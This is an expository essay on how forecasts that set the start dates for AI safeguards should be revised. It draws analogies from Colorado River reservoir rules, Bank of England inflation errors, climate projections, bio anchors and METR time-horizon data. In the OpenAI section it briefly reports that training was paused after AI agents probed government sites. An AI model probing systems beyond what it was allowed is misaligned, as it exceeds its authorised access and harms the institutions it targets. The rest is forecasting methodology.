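If the developer starts in month 7 and the change was only a level shift, the start is 5 months early, so the expected loss is 5*a* × (1 − *p*). If the developer starts in month 12 and growth has shifted, the start is 5 months late, so the expected loss is 45*a* × *p*. The two expected losses are equal when *p* is 10%. At even odds, the expected loss is 2.5*a* for starting in month 7 and 22.5*a* for starting in month 12. Starting halfway between them, in the middle of month 9, has an expected loss of 12.5*a*, still much worse than starting in month 7.

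The developer can also wait for the next quarterly reading in month 9. If that reading showed for certain whether growth had shifted, the developer would start at once if it had, two months late, and wait until month 12 if it hadn't. The expected loss would be 18*a* × *p*, which is lower than the loss from starting in month 7 if *p* is below about 22%. In practice, the two growth rates differ by half a doubling a quarter and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a developer that sets its threshold halfway between them will misjudge about one case in five. Allowing for those mistakes lowers the break-even probability to about 16%.

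The quarterly figures give a little evidence about *p*. Growth of 2 doublings in one quarter and 1 in the next suggests a jump, while 1.5 in both suggests faster growth, unless the new chips arrived gradually. Growth of 1 and then 2 is hard to interpret, because it could be a jump or the start of growth even faster than 6 doublings a year. A developer that knows why its compute grew usually has better evidence. If the extra doubling came from a data centre that opened early, and next year's budget hasn't changed, a growth shift is unlikely. If researchers have started to rely on AI systems for experiments, the developer has good reason to expect further acceleration.

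The developer can write a rule in advance that sets the trigger level using the fastest growth rate with at least a 10% chance of being met or exceeded. If that rate is 6 doublings a year, the trigger is 11-fold growth and the team starts in month 7. If the next reading points to a jump, the developer can slow the project, having paid for two months of early work. It can reduce that cost by starting with the cheap design stage, as long as the expensive stage can start after month 7.

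### When growth falls short

Now suppose effective compute has grown by only 1 doubling by month 6. If this is a level shift, the models reach 160 hours in month 27 and the latest safe start is month 18. If growth has halved to 2 doublings a year, they reach 160 hours in month 48 and the latest safe start is month 39.

Those dates are 21 months apart, and starting late loses the developer much more than starting early. If the developer postpones the work to month 39 after a level shift, it is 21 months late and loses 189*a*. If it starts in month 18 after a growth shift, it is 21 months early and loses 21*a*. Waiting until month 39 is justified only if the developer puts the chance of a level shift below 10%.

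It doesn't have to decide in month 6, because nothing is due until month 15 at the earliest. A cumulative-sum chart for slow growth would give its alarm in month 12, just as the chart for fast growth did. That is soon enough to postpone a trigger, though too late to bring one forward. The compute trigger also moves later without any decision. Under it, the work would start in month 18 after the level shift, which is on time, and in month 30 after the growth shift, which is 9 months early but much later than planned.

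Lowering *r* in the formula would delay the start further, and it is the risky step. At 2 doublings a year, the trigger level rises to 6.5 doublings, or about 91-fold growth. If the developer adopts this trigger and growth rebounds to 6 doublings a year just as it reaches that level, the last 1.5 doublings take 3 months and the safeguard is 6 months late. Such a rebound is quite possible if a delayed data centre caused the slowdown, since the chips may all arrive together.

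Before raising the trigger level, the developer should know why growth slowed and have reason to think the cause will last through the lead time. Tests of the horizon should also be consistent with the slower path. If compute is below the assumed path but models are improving on schedule, the developer has probably mismeasured algorithmic efficiency or moved compute to a more productive use.

This is the case for a rule that tightens the trigger automatically but loosens it only after a review. Tightening can't wait for a meeting because the lead time for the safeguard has already started. Loosening can wait, and the review guards against a team that doesn't want to build the safeguard and uses one slow quarter as a reason to delay it.

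Random fluctuations steadily push one-way rules in the cautious direction. Suppose the developer treats every quarterly surprise as a level shift and moves its start date earlier after fast growth but never later after slow growth. If the surprises have a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings a quarter, their running total over five quarters peaks at about 0.4 doublings on average, so the work would start roughly a month early without any real drift. That is tolerable once, but over several years, or if the developer treated each surprise as a change in the growth rate, the trigger could end up far from any sensible forecast. The review therefore needs a fixed date and the authority to loosen the rule.

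### OpenAI's pauses and its spending plans

OpenAI's inputs drifted in both directions in 2026. In August the company said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models again. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

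A pause is a downward level shift if growth afterwards returns to its old rate. At 4 doublings a year, two weeks without growth lowers compute by about 0.15 doublings, half of the ordinary quarterly fluctuation in the invented example, and delays every later date by two weeks. Even a two-week delay is probably too long, since OpenAI stopped one kind of training and kept its chips and researchers, who could use the time for other work. The September pause could justify a longer delay if it lasted for months, but a forecaster would have to allow for fast growth once it ended. Neither pause is evidence that OpenAI's compute will grow more slowly over several years. A trigger based on the most capable models from any company should hardly move when one company pauses, unless that company is well ahead.

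The pauses also differ from a chip shortage because OpenAI stopped in response to how its models had behaved, so the drift was itself a safety measure. A forecast should include this drift if someone will score it afterwards, but not if it assumes no action.

The company's spending plans, by contrast, grew. In February, *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters report, said OpenAI was aiming for about $600 billion in total compute spending through 2030. *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (Mint) later gave a figure of about $750 billion, following new agreements with cloud companies. In July, the company showed investors a presentation with a figure of $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

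An increase from $600 billion to $856 billion is 43%, or about half a doubling. If all of it were additional research compute, spread proportionally across every year, it would be a level shift. In the invented example, where research compute doubles twice a year, that shift would bring the forecast date forward by at most three months.

But we can't tell from the total which years the extra money belongs to. Suppose the original plan started with $50 billion in 2026 and grew by 45% a year, for a total of about $600 billion by 2030. OpenAI could reach $856 billion in two ways.

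| | Spending in 2026 | Growth a year | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $50 billion | 45% | $221 billion |
| Level shift | $71 billion | 45% | $315 billion |
| Growth shift | $50 billion | about 65% | about $366 billion |

A level shift gives the developer 43% more compute for this year's models. A growth shift gives it no more this year and about 13% more next year, so a trigger due within a year would barely move, but a trigger for 2030 would move a good deal. Anyone using the plan has to find the yearly figures first.

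Dollars are also an imperfect measure of training compute. The $856 billion covers computing resources and infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The capacity described in Mint is for running models as well as developing them, and OpenAI's costs for running its models had already grown fourfold in 2025, according to Business Standard. More users could explain much of the increase, and so could higher chip and electricity prices, which would raise spending without adding compute.

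The compute plan also depends on revenue, and would probably shrink if revenue disappointed. The July presentation projects revenue growing from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and Tom's Hardware reports that the money OpenAI raised in March could run out in 2028 under the company's own financial model. Signed contracts are firmer than plans, but *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein counted only $614 billion of spending through 2030 under the contracts OpenAI had disclosed. That estimate assumes that every contract goes ahead on schedule, so delayed or cancelled data centres would reduce it.

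Despite these reasons for caution, a forecaster should still take the increase into account. The company raised its plan by nearly half in five months, which is a reason to give faster growth more weight. Under an asymmetric rule, that may be enough to bring a trigger forward. But the company's earlier statements are a reason not to follow each announcement closely. Before the $600 billion target, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of a commitment to spend $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. The two figures may not cover the same years, but a trigger tied to the headlines would have moved later and then earlier again within months.

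### Shortage rules on the Colorado River

Managers of the Colorado River have long acted on a forecast that they update as new data arrive. The river fills two large reservoirs, Lake Powell upstream and Lake Mead downstream, which supply cities and farms in the American Southwest. Each month, the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the dams, publishes a projection of reservoir levels for the next two years. Its main version assumes a median inflow, meaning the river is equally likely to bring more water or less.

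The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages and Coordinated Operations* (2007) tied the amount of water Arizona, California and Nevada could use each year to the level projected for Lake Mead on January 1. In a normal year, the three states shared 7.5 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep).

| Projected level of Lake Mead on January 1 | Water for the three states | Reduction |
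|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,050 feet | 7.167 million acre-feet | 0.333 million |
| Below 1,050, down to 1,025 feet | 7.083 million acre-feet | 0.417 million |
| Below 1,025 feet | 7.0 million acre-feet | 0.5 million |

The August projection determined the next year's reductions, which gave water users more than four months to prepare. For January 1, 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation projected a level of 1,055.88 feet, about 19 feet below the shortage trigger and 6 feet above the next tier, so the smallest reduction in the table applied. A 2019 drought agreement added further cuts. Under the rules, the government could also respond earlier by releasing less of certain stored water if the May projection showed that releasing it would cause a shortage the next year.

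This method handles level shifts well. Each projection starts from the water actually in the reservoirs, so one wet or dry month changes the forecast without anyone rewriting the rule. A lasting decline in the river's flow is harder to handle because, like a growth shift, it would make the projections too high until the forecasters lowered the inflow they assume. By 2026 the drought in the basin had lasted 26 years.

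Even a well-timed trigger helps little if the action it starts is too small. The Water Education Foundation's *Milestone Colorado River Management Plan Mostly Worked Amid Epic Drought, Review Finds* quotes an assessment that Lake Mead had not risen substantially under the 2007 rules, largely because the downstream states were using more water than the system could supply.

The 2007 rules expire at the end of 2026. Two months before their replacement was ready, the Bureau's June projection still assumed that the old rules would continue. This no-action forecast showed Lake Powell falling in spring 2027 to the lowest level at which its dam can generate power. Basin Now's *Bureau Of Reclamation Releases ‘June 24-Month Study’* (2026) reports that the Bureau said the projection did not reflect its recent drought measures and presented it as a reminder that the river needed new rules.

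The seven states that share the Colorado River could not agree on long-term rules, so the federal government adopted its own on August 21, 2026. A general framework lasts until 2036, and under it the government expects to issue detailed rules for two years at a time. The first set, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), covers 2027 and 2028.

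For Lake Mead, the new rules abandon the tiers. The three states lose 1.25 million acre-feet in each of the two years, whatever the August projection shows. That is two and a half times the largest reduction in the 2007 table. With the reservoirs at record lows, a shortage was in little doubt, and a fixed cut is easier to plan for. The projections now trigger talks. If any monthly projection shows Lake Mead below 1,010 feet within the next 12 months, the government must consult the states and tribes about further action. If the lake looks likely to reach 1,125 feet, it must consult the three states about giving them more water.

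At Lake Powell, the forecast still directly triggers action under the new rules. The dam cannot generate power below 3,490 feet, and long releases through its lower outlets could make it less reliable. The rules are therefore meant to keep the lake above 3,500 feet, with a target of 3,510 for extra safety. These margins matter because the forecast assumes median inflow, so by the time it reached 3,490 feet, the lake would be as likely as not to fall that low.

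From October to April, the Bureau recalculates the forecast each month. If it falls below 3,510 feet, the Bureau cuts the year's release by enough to make up the shortfall, but not below 6 million acre-feet. If the lake is on course to end the water year above 3,565 feet, the Bureau also releases half of the surplus. Between those levels, it leaves the release unchanged. If the projection falls below 3,500 feet, the government consults the states and tribes on further steps, which can include cutting the release to as little as 5 million acre-feet.

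Loosening here is partial but automatic, unlike under a rule that requires a review first. Automatic loosening is reasonable for a reservoir because the Bureau measures the lake's level directly and can correct a mistaken release the following month, at least until April. But a developer that wrongly postpones a nine-month project can't recover the lost time.

The Bureau has already had to use the rules for uncertainty. In August the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) projected that Lake Powell would begin the water year on October 1 between 3,510 and 3,540 feet. It expected to release between 6 and 7 million acre-feet that year and postponed the exact figure until April, when most of the winter's snow has fallen. Western Water's *Lake Powell faces low-elevation operations in 2027* (2026) describes the two official projections the Bureau publishes until then, one for a release of 6 million acre-feet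 and one for 7 million. Both use the same monthly releases from October to April, chosen to protect the 3,510-foot level, so the Bureau can act cautiously through the winter without committing to either total. A developer that starts the design stage in month 7 and waits until month 9 to commit to the rest is taking a similar approach.

The new rules may not last two years. Nevada's state government and two of its water agencies sued to annul them three days after the federal government issued them, according to The National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*. If the rules do last, the federal government must begin work on the next set by October 1, 2027, 15 months before they expire.

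## Separating input error from model error

In month 6, the hypothetical developer measures a 40-hour horizon for its models, twice the 20 hours it had forecast. Its effective compute grew eightfold in those six months instead of the assumed fourfold, so part of the error comes from the input. To find out how much, the developer can rerun the old forecast with its actual compute.

### Rerunning the old forecast

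The rerun changes only the input. The developer keeps the response coefficient of 0.5 and the starting horizon of 10 hours, and replaces the 2 doublings of effective compute it had assumed with the 3 it observed. The old model then gives

10 hours × 2^(0.5 × 3) ≈ 28 hours.

| | Doublings of effective compute by month 6 | Horizon in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 2 (assumed) | 20 hours |
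| Rerun | 3 (observed) | about 28 hours |
| Test result | 3 (observed) | 40 hours |

The miss between 20 and 40 hours is one doubling. Half of it, from 20 to 28 hours, is input error, and the other half, from 28 to 40, is model error plus noise.

The split between input error and model error depends on which one the developer corrects first. Suppose the true coefficient is two thirds, which would explain the whole remainder. If the developer corrected the coefficient first and kept the assumed compute, the forecast would rise from 20 to about 25 hours. Model error would then be a third of a doubling and input error two thirds. A higher coefficient and extra compute amplify each other, and their joint effect (a sixth of a doubling here) counts as part of whichever error the developer corrects second. Correcting the input first is more practical, because the developer can measure its compute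 but doesn't yet know the right coefficient.

A remainder can also come from an error in the starting level, even if the coefficient is right. If the models' true horizon in month 0 was 14 hours when the tests showed 10, the old coefficient gives 14 × 2^1.5, or about 40 hours, which fits just as well. Correcting the starting level leaves the horizon's growth rate unchanged, whereas raising the coefficient increases the gain from every further doubling of compute. Retesting the old model more carefully would help distinguish the two errors.

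Noise could also explain the remainder. If a single test of the horizon is typically off by a third of a doubling, a remainder of half a doubling is only one and a half times the usual error. The input error is the difference between two runs of the old model, so it depends on the compute figures but not on that test. If effective compute had really grown by 3.5 doublings, the input error would be three quarters of a doubling and the remainder a quarter.

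### The Bank of England's inflation forecast of August 2021

The Bank of England applied this method to a much larger forecast error. In August 2021 it expected inflation to peak at 4% at the end of the year and then fall towards 2%. Inflation instead reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. In *Learning from forecast errors*, Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) worked out what the Bank would have forecast if it had known the actual paths of its conditioning variables in advance. They used COMPASS, the Bank's main model of the British economy, and chose shocks that made each path in the model match what had happened.

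| Source of the miss in the last quarter of 2022 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | 3.9 |
| Other world prices | 1.9 |
| Weaker pound | 0.4 |
| Remaining paths (by subtraction) | −0.5 |
| **All conditioning paths** | **5.7** |
| Everything else | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **8.2** |

The remaining paths include the Bank of England's own interest rate. According to the Bank, financial markets had expected the rate to rise by 0.45 percentage points, but it rose by 5.15, which held inflation down.

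Abiry and colleagues used the latest version of COMPASS, in which Bank staff had improved the treatment of energy after the price surge, so this was not quite a rerun of the old forecast. A model improved with hindsight may explain more of the forecast error than the old one could have, and some of the old model's error would then be counted as input error.

A second calculation by the Bank of England shows why the model's version matters. The Bank ran the surprise in foreign export prices through the models its staff had used in August 2021, and it explained almost 1 point of the miss. Staff estimate that export prices may have contributed a further 2 points, because companies passed on higher costs faster and more fully than usual. By the strict procedure, those 2 points are model error, since the Bank would have missed them even with perfect knowledge of export prices. They would count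 as input error under a newer model with stronger pass-through.

Abiry and colleagues add that another model could divide the forecast error differently, and that the division depends on why each path moved. Interest rates are a particular problem because the Bank raised them partly in response to the other shocks, and fixing them at their actual values treats that response as a separate surprise. This matters especially for national output, which was 1.9% below forecast at the end of 2023. The conditioning paths account for 1.6 points of that shortfall, and higher interest rates were a large part of the drag.

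AI developers have the same problem with compute. If the hypothetical developer's extra doubling of compute happened because a surprisingly capable AI system had attracted investors, the rerun would count an error that began in the forecasting model as an input error.

The conditioning paths explain much less of what happened after the peak. Since August 2021, inflation has been nearly 2 points higher on average than the Bank of England forecast two years ahead, and most of that miss remains when the forecasts are rerun with the actual paths. Energy prices fell faster than the forecasts made from late 2021 to mid-2022 had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast, so correcting those forecasts for energy makes the miss larger. Bank staff think that higher inflation raised wages, and higher wages raised prices again, by more than their models allowed. The Bank's error at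 the peak was therefore mostly input error, but its error about how long high inflation would last was mostly model error.

Forecast error that the paths don't explain can also include the effects of shocks to things the Bank had not conditioned on. To allow for these, the Bank compares its record with those of other forecasters and simple statistical models, which faced the same events. Their accuracy also fell after 2020, and none of them beat the Bank over the past decade. This suggests that a more volatile economy was largely responsible, though forecasters who shared a mistaken assumption would also have made similar errors.

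### Climate projections, divided by forcing

Hausfather and colleagues did not rerun the old climate models. They took the temperatures and forcings that each projection had published and calculated how much warming it implied for a given amount of forcing. They scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air and called it the implied transient climate response:

implied response = 3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*.

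Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in human-caused forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They estimated the ratio by regressing temperature on forcing over the projection period. They then calculated the same quantity from observations, and called a projection consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

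Suppose a model projected 0.9 degrees of warming from 1.8 watts per square meter of extra forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.6 degrees with 1.2 watts. The projection was 50% too high, but warming per watt was 0.5 degrees in both cases, so the whole miss is input error.

Of the 17 projections, 10 matched the observed warming over time, and 14 matched once the comparison allowed for forcing. Five went from inconsistent to consistent, and one, J. M. Mitchell's from 1970, got worse. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's authors, writes that Mitchell's projection had predicted the temperature well only because two errors offset each other: its climate was too sensitive and its forcing was too low.

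The correction left the average skill score unchanged at 0.69, where 1 is a perfect projection and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. Some scores rose sharply, but others fell because the correction exposed errors that had cancelled out. Forcing is also hard to measure, and dividing by an uncertain number widens the confidence interval, so a projection is more likely to count as consistent. The rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections is therefore weaker evidence for the models' physics than it looks.

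James Hansen's 1988 projections show both the value of the method and its limits. Hansen published three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, and its forcing grew 27% faster than observed. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to adjust for the forcing error leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty. In Scenario A, forcing grew 97% faster than observed, and correcting for this raised the scenario's skill score from 0.38 to 0.81.

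Scenario C came from the same model, so it should have passed too, but its score fell from 0.66 to 0.28. Hansen had assumed almost no further increase in forcing after 2000. The oceans take a long time to warm, so temperature keeps rising after forcing levels off. The ratio Δ*T*/Δ*F* then includes delayed warming from earlier forcing and makes the model look too sensitive. The method works only if forcing changes fairly steadily.

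A forecaster who divides horizon growth by compute growth will make the same mistake after a slowdown. In the invented example, research compute and the horizon both double twice a year, so the long-run ratio is 1. Suppose compute growth then halves to one doubling a year. With the slow adjustment described earlier, algorithmic efficiency still gains 1.6 doublings in the first year, so the horizon gains 0.5 × (1 + 1.6) = 1.3 doublings. The ratio rises to 1.3 although the model hasn't changed. Rerunning the full model avoids the mistake because it includes the delay.

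The economist Ross McKitrick objects to the regression. He finds that temperature fluctuates around a trend, while forcing accumulates and doesn't return to a fixed trend. Regressing one kind of series on the other can produce a coefficient that looks precise but means little. When he used year-to-year changes instead, the models still didn't differ significantly from observations, but the confidence intervals were so wide that they included zero and negative responses. He concludes that the records are too short to test the models this way.

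He also argues that natural events make Hansen's forecasts look more accurate in a simple comparison of trends. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the early 1990s, and El Niño affected later years. After he removes both effects, the observed warming since 1988 falls from 0.20 to 0.15 degrees per decade, and only Hansen's Scenario C still matches. But that comparison doesn't correct for forcing, so it can't show whether the physics or the emissions assumptions were wrong.

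McKitrick's warning about short records is fair, and Hausfather and colleagues make a similar one about the most recent projections. His alternative of using year-to-year changes has a serious drawback, which he acknowledges, because it discards most of the information about slow effects such as warming. Still, the 17 projections cover overlapping years, so they are not 17 independent tests.

Compute and time horizons have an even shorter history, and both have risen almost continuously, so a regression of one on the other would fit closely even if the assumed link were wrong. The comparisons within the Llama and Qwen families avoid this problem.

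Leaving out an input can also hide model error. Many early projections included only carbon dioxide. In a comment published with McKitrick's post, Nic Lewis points out that total forcing has grown more than 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone since 1970. If such a model got both carbon dioxide and warming right, it must therefore have been too sensitive, because it produced from carbon dioxide alone the warming that other gases helped cause.

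### Cotra's inputs after five years

AI capable of transforming the economy, which Ajeya Cotra forecast in 2020, has not arrived, so nobody can yet measure her total error, but her inputs can be compared with what happened. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares them with forecasts from a 2022 tournament for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The last column of the table is based on Scott Alexander's retrospective, as quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

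| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | Cotra close |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | Cotra close on price |
| Time for the compute needed for a fixed result to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | about 0.6 years |

Some of these verdicts changed over time. When Hadshar compared the forecasts with estimates from 2022 and 2023, the superforecasters' spending figure was already too low, but Cotra's was still more than ten times the cost of the largest known run, so her assumption looked much too high at the time.

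Her large error was in algorithmic progress. She had assumed efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, but it grew by about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones.

Hadshar's comparison includes a rerun of Cotra's model that uses superforecasters' median forecasts of the inputs instead of observed values. With the rest of the model unchanged, the median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. Most of the shift comes from the superforecasters expecting spending to grow and prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did.

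A rough calculation shows the effect of correcting algorithmic progress alone. Under Cotra's assumptions, spending, price and algorithms each add about 0.4 doublings of effective compute a year, or 1.2 in total, which gives 30 doublings between 2025 and 2050. If algorithmic efficiency has instead tripled every year since 2020, the total is about 2.4 doublings a year. Effective compute would then have been 6 doublings ahead of her path in 2025, and the remaining 24 would take ten years at that rate, which moves the date from 2050 to 2035.

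This calculation leaves out her model's spending limits and her wide uncertainty about how much compute such AI needs. But 15 years is most of the roughly 20-year error described in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, so on this calculation her miss was mainly input error.

The result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. If we apply Aaron Scher's estimate of sixtyfold a year to the whole period since 2020, the same calculation gives a date in 2025, which would make her model too optimistic instead of too pessimistic. Scher measured more recent models on different tests, so his figure isn't a fair replacement for hers. But a critic and a defender could each choose a published estimate and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

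*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* places the main fault in Cotra's estimate of how much compute human-level AI requires. An error in that estimate is model error, because the requirement links the input to the outcome. Correcting the figure for algorithmic progress would not remove it. The dispute will be hard to settle before human-level AI exists, because until then the requirement can only be forecast.

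### Why the time horizon sped up

Researchers can already compare Whitfill and colleagues' shorter-term forecast with 2026 data. Under their model, the horizon should have kept growing at roughly its old rate, because OpenAI's projected compute stays near its trend until about 2028. They fitted the model to 2019–2025 data and caution that they can't guarantee the relationship will hold afterwards.

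METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. (METR later lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would lengthen the 89 days only slightly.) OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. If horizons had then doubled every 196 days, the best models would have reached about 6 hours in March 2026. That month, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The 196-day trend was therefore too low by at least 1.4 doublings, although METR had changed its task suite between the two measurements.

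The horizon could grow faster because training compute grows faster, algorithmic efficiency grows faster, the horizon responds more strongly to both, or some combination of these. If compute grows fivefold a year (2.3 doublings), efficiency grows 3.5-fold (1.8 doublings), and the response coefficient is 0.454, the horizon doubles 0.454 × (2.3 + 1.8), or about 1.9, times a year. This matches the old trend, as expected, because Whitfill and colleagues chose the 3.5 to account for past horizon growth. A doubling every 89 days is 4.1 doublings a year.

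| If only this changed | Old value | Value needed for 4.1 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of training compute | 5-fold a year | about 150-fold a year |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3.5-fold a year | about 100-fold a year |
| Response coefficient | 0.454 | about 1 |

Faster growth in training compute can't be the main explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still put that growth at about fivefold a year, far below 150-fold. When METR examined the more recent speed-up at Anthropic, it was also confident that training compute was not the cause.

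An unmeasured input is more plausible. Whitfill and colleagues' compute figures cover training and experiments but not inference, and models now often reason at length before they answer. Algorithmic efficiency may also have grown much faster, especially through reinforcement learning. Scher's sixtyfold estimate is fairly close to the value in the table, but it is based on benchmark results. Using it to explain the horizon's faster growth is therefore nearly circular, because benchmarks and the horizon both measure capability.

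The relationship between compute and horizon length may itself have changed. The coefficient of 0.454 comes from models that differed mainly in pre-training, and reinforcement learning may turn additional compute into longer horizons more effectively. However, the evidence from Llama and Qwen suggested that the coefficient falls as compute grows. A similar comparison of models with more reinforcement learning, with the algorithms held fixed, would directly test whether reinforcement learning raises the coefficient.

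AI systems that help with research would also change how capabilities respond to inputs. METR tentatively found that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which supports this explanation. But that acceleration began in October 2025, so it can't explain the faster horizon growth of 2024.

More measurements in 2026 would help show whether any change in the growth rate will last. A move to reinforcement learning might produce one large gain, after which growth returns to its old rate, whereas AI research assistants might keep accelerating growth. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit. Horizons of 20 hours and 100 hours could both be recorded as "at least 16 hours".

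That lower bound shows that a forecast of 6 hours was too low, but not by how much. If a rerun with observed compute raised the forecast to 10 hours, the input error would be about 0.7 doublings, and the remainder would be at least another 0.7 but could be several times larger. These results also cannot show whether the horizon's growth has since slowed, sped up again or returned to trend, or whether the coefficient has started to fall at the frontier.

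The ceiling would affect the invented developer from month 4, when its models would pass 16 hours on the original path. The danger level of 160 hours is 3.3 doublings beyond that. The developer needs tests with longer tasks before it can score its forecast for month 6.

### Fixing the test in advance

A forecaster can make model error disappear by calculating the input from the test result. Suppose the invented developer's records show that training compute gained 1.5 doublings by month 6. The horizon gained 2 doublings, which at a coefficient of 0.5 requires 4 doublings of effective compute. The developer could attribute the other 2.5 to algorithmic efficiency. If it reruns the forecast with this figure, it gets exactly 40 hours and no model error. This method would produce a perfect match with any test result, so the match is not evidence that the model is accurate.

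To avoid this, the developer has to estimate efficiency without using the horizon. For example, it could measure how much less compute its new methods need than its old ones to predict a fixed set of text equally well. This estimate may miss gains from reinforcement learning, but then those gains remain in the model error, where the developer can investigate them.

Choosing the model after the event can also hide errors, as with the Bank of England's newer models, which have stronger pass-through. The developer should keep a working copy of the original model, including any judgmental adjustments. The developer can also score a revised model, but a good score on the data that prompted the revision doesn't show that it can forecast.

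When a forecaster publishes several scenarios, they can later point to the one that came closest, while a critic can point to the one that missed by most. Hansen at least stated in 1988 which of his scenarios he found most plausible. Forecasters and critics can also choose the date and version of the data that suit them. Abiry and colleagues found that the Bank of England's estimates of current economic growth differed from the first official figures by more than 1 point only during the pandemic, but differed by that much from figures published three years later in several periods. Researchers also revise estimates of training compute and time horizons.

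The invented developer could write the following rule in month 0. The developer will keep the coefficient at 0.5 and the starting horizon at 10 hours, take training compute from its own records, and measure efficiency with the text-prediction test. In months 6 and 12, it will score the forecast in doublings, correcting the input first, and it will repeat the calculation if either measurement changes. If the error that remains after this correction is more than twice the usual error of a horizon test, the developer will treat it as evidence against the model.

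If that usual error is a third of a doubling, the limit is two thirds. The remainder in month 6 is half a doubling, which is below the limit, so the developer can't yet reject its model, but it can't assume the model is right either. It may have to change the safeguard's start date before it gets a clearer answer in month 12.

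## Moving the trigger when past forecasts have erred

When the hypothetical developer reruns its month 6 forecast with the compute it actually used, the forecast is still half a doubling too low. Before the month 12 test, the developer has to decide how much of that error to correct for in the trigger, and the right correction depends on the kind of error.

### Bias, a wrong coefficient and a wide spread

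Suppose a forecaster has scored several past forecasts, each rerun with the observed input. She can divide every error into parts:

error = α + β × (growth of the input) + noise.

If α isn't zero, the forecasts have a bias, a constant error that doesn't depend on how much the input grows. If β isn't zero, the response coefficient is wrong, and the error increases as the input grows. The standard deviation of the noise measures the spread of the errors. A forecaster who finds a bias should shift her forecasts by a constant, while correcting the coefficient changes the critical input level. If the spread is wider than expected, the central forecast can stay the same, but the developer needs a larger safety margin.

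The typical size of past errors doesn't show which correction to make. In the developer's original plan, before its compute left the assumed path, the latest safe start had a mean of month 15 and a standard deviation of 4 months. By the cost-ratio rule, the best start was about month 10. Suppose the developer's forecast dates for earlier milestones had a root-mean-square error of 6 months. The square of that figure is the squared bias plus the squared standard deviation of the errors, so very different combinations of bias and standard deviation could produce it.

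| Past forecast dates | Standard deviation | Corrected mean | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months too late on average | 4 months | month 10.5 | about month 5 |
| Right on average | 6 months | month 15 | about month 7 |
| 4.5 months too early on average | 4 months | month 19.5 | about month 14 |

In the middle row, the forecasts were unbiased, but the start still moves from month 10 to month 7 because 15 − 1.28 × 6 is about 7. A developer that kept the start at month 10 would have a 20% chance of being late instead of 10%.

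### Finding bias in a short record

The simplest test for bias is to average the errors and check whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. Abiry and colleagues do this for the Bank of England's forecasts, adjusting for the overlap between forecast periods. Most of the same surprises affect the errors of two year-ahead forecasts made a quarter apart, so eight quarterly errors contain less information than eight independent ones.

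An average over the whole record can also hide a bias that changes sign. The Bank's forecasts of wage growth one and two years ahead were too high before the Covid pandemic, partly because productivity grew slowly. After the pandemic they were too low. Bank staff think this was because workers resisted the fall in their real pay when energy prices rose, and because employers found it harder to recruit. Averaging the two periods would have cancelled out some of the errors and made the forecasts look less biased than they were in either period.

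Abiry and colleagues therefore calculate the average error over a rolling window of 16 quarters. But every window is another chance to find a bias that isn't there. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false finding 64% of the time. With overlapping windows the chance is lower, but still far above 5%. The fluctuation test, which Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi introduced in 2010, corrects for this by requiring a larger average error before any single window counts as evidence of bias. By this test, the Bank's wage forecasts were too high in some periods and too low in others.

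The wage forecasts also show why correcting a bias is risky. If the Bank had lowered its forecasts by their average pre-pandemic error, its later errors would have been larger. A forecaster who corrects a bias assumes that the cause of the past errors persists, so she should look for that cause first. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank's rate-setters attributed the errors to high inflation feeding into wages, and they adjusted their forecasts to make inflation and wage growth more persistent. Abiry and colleagues report that this helped reduce the errors.

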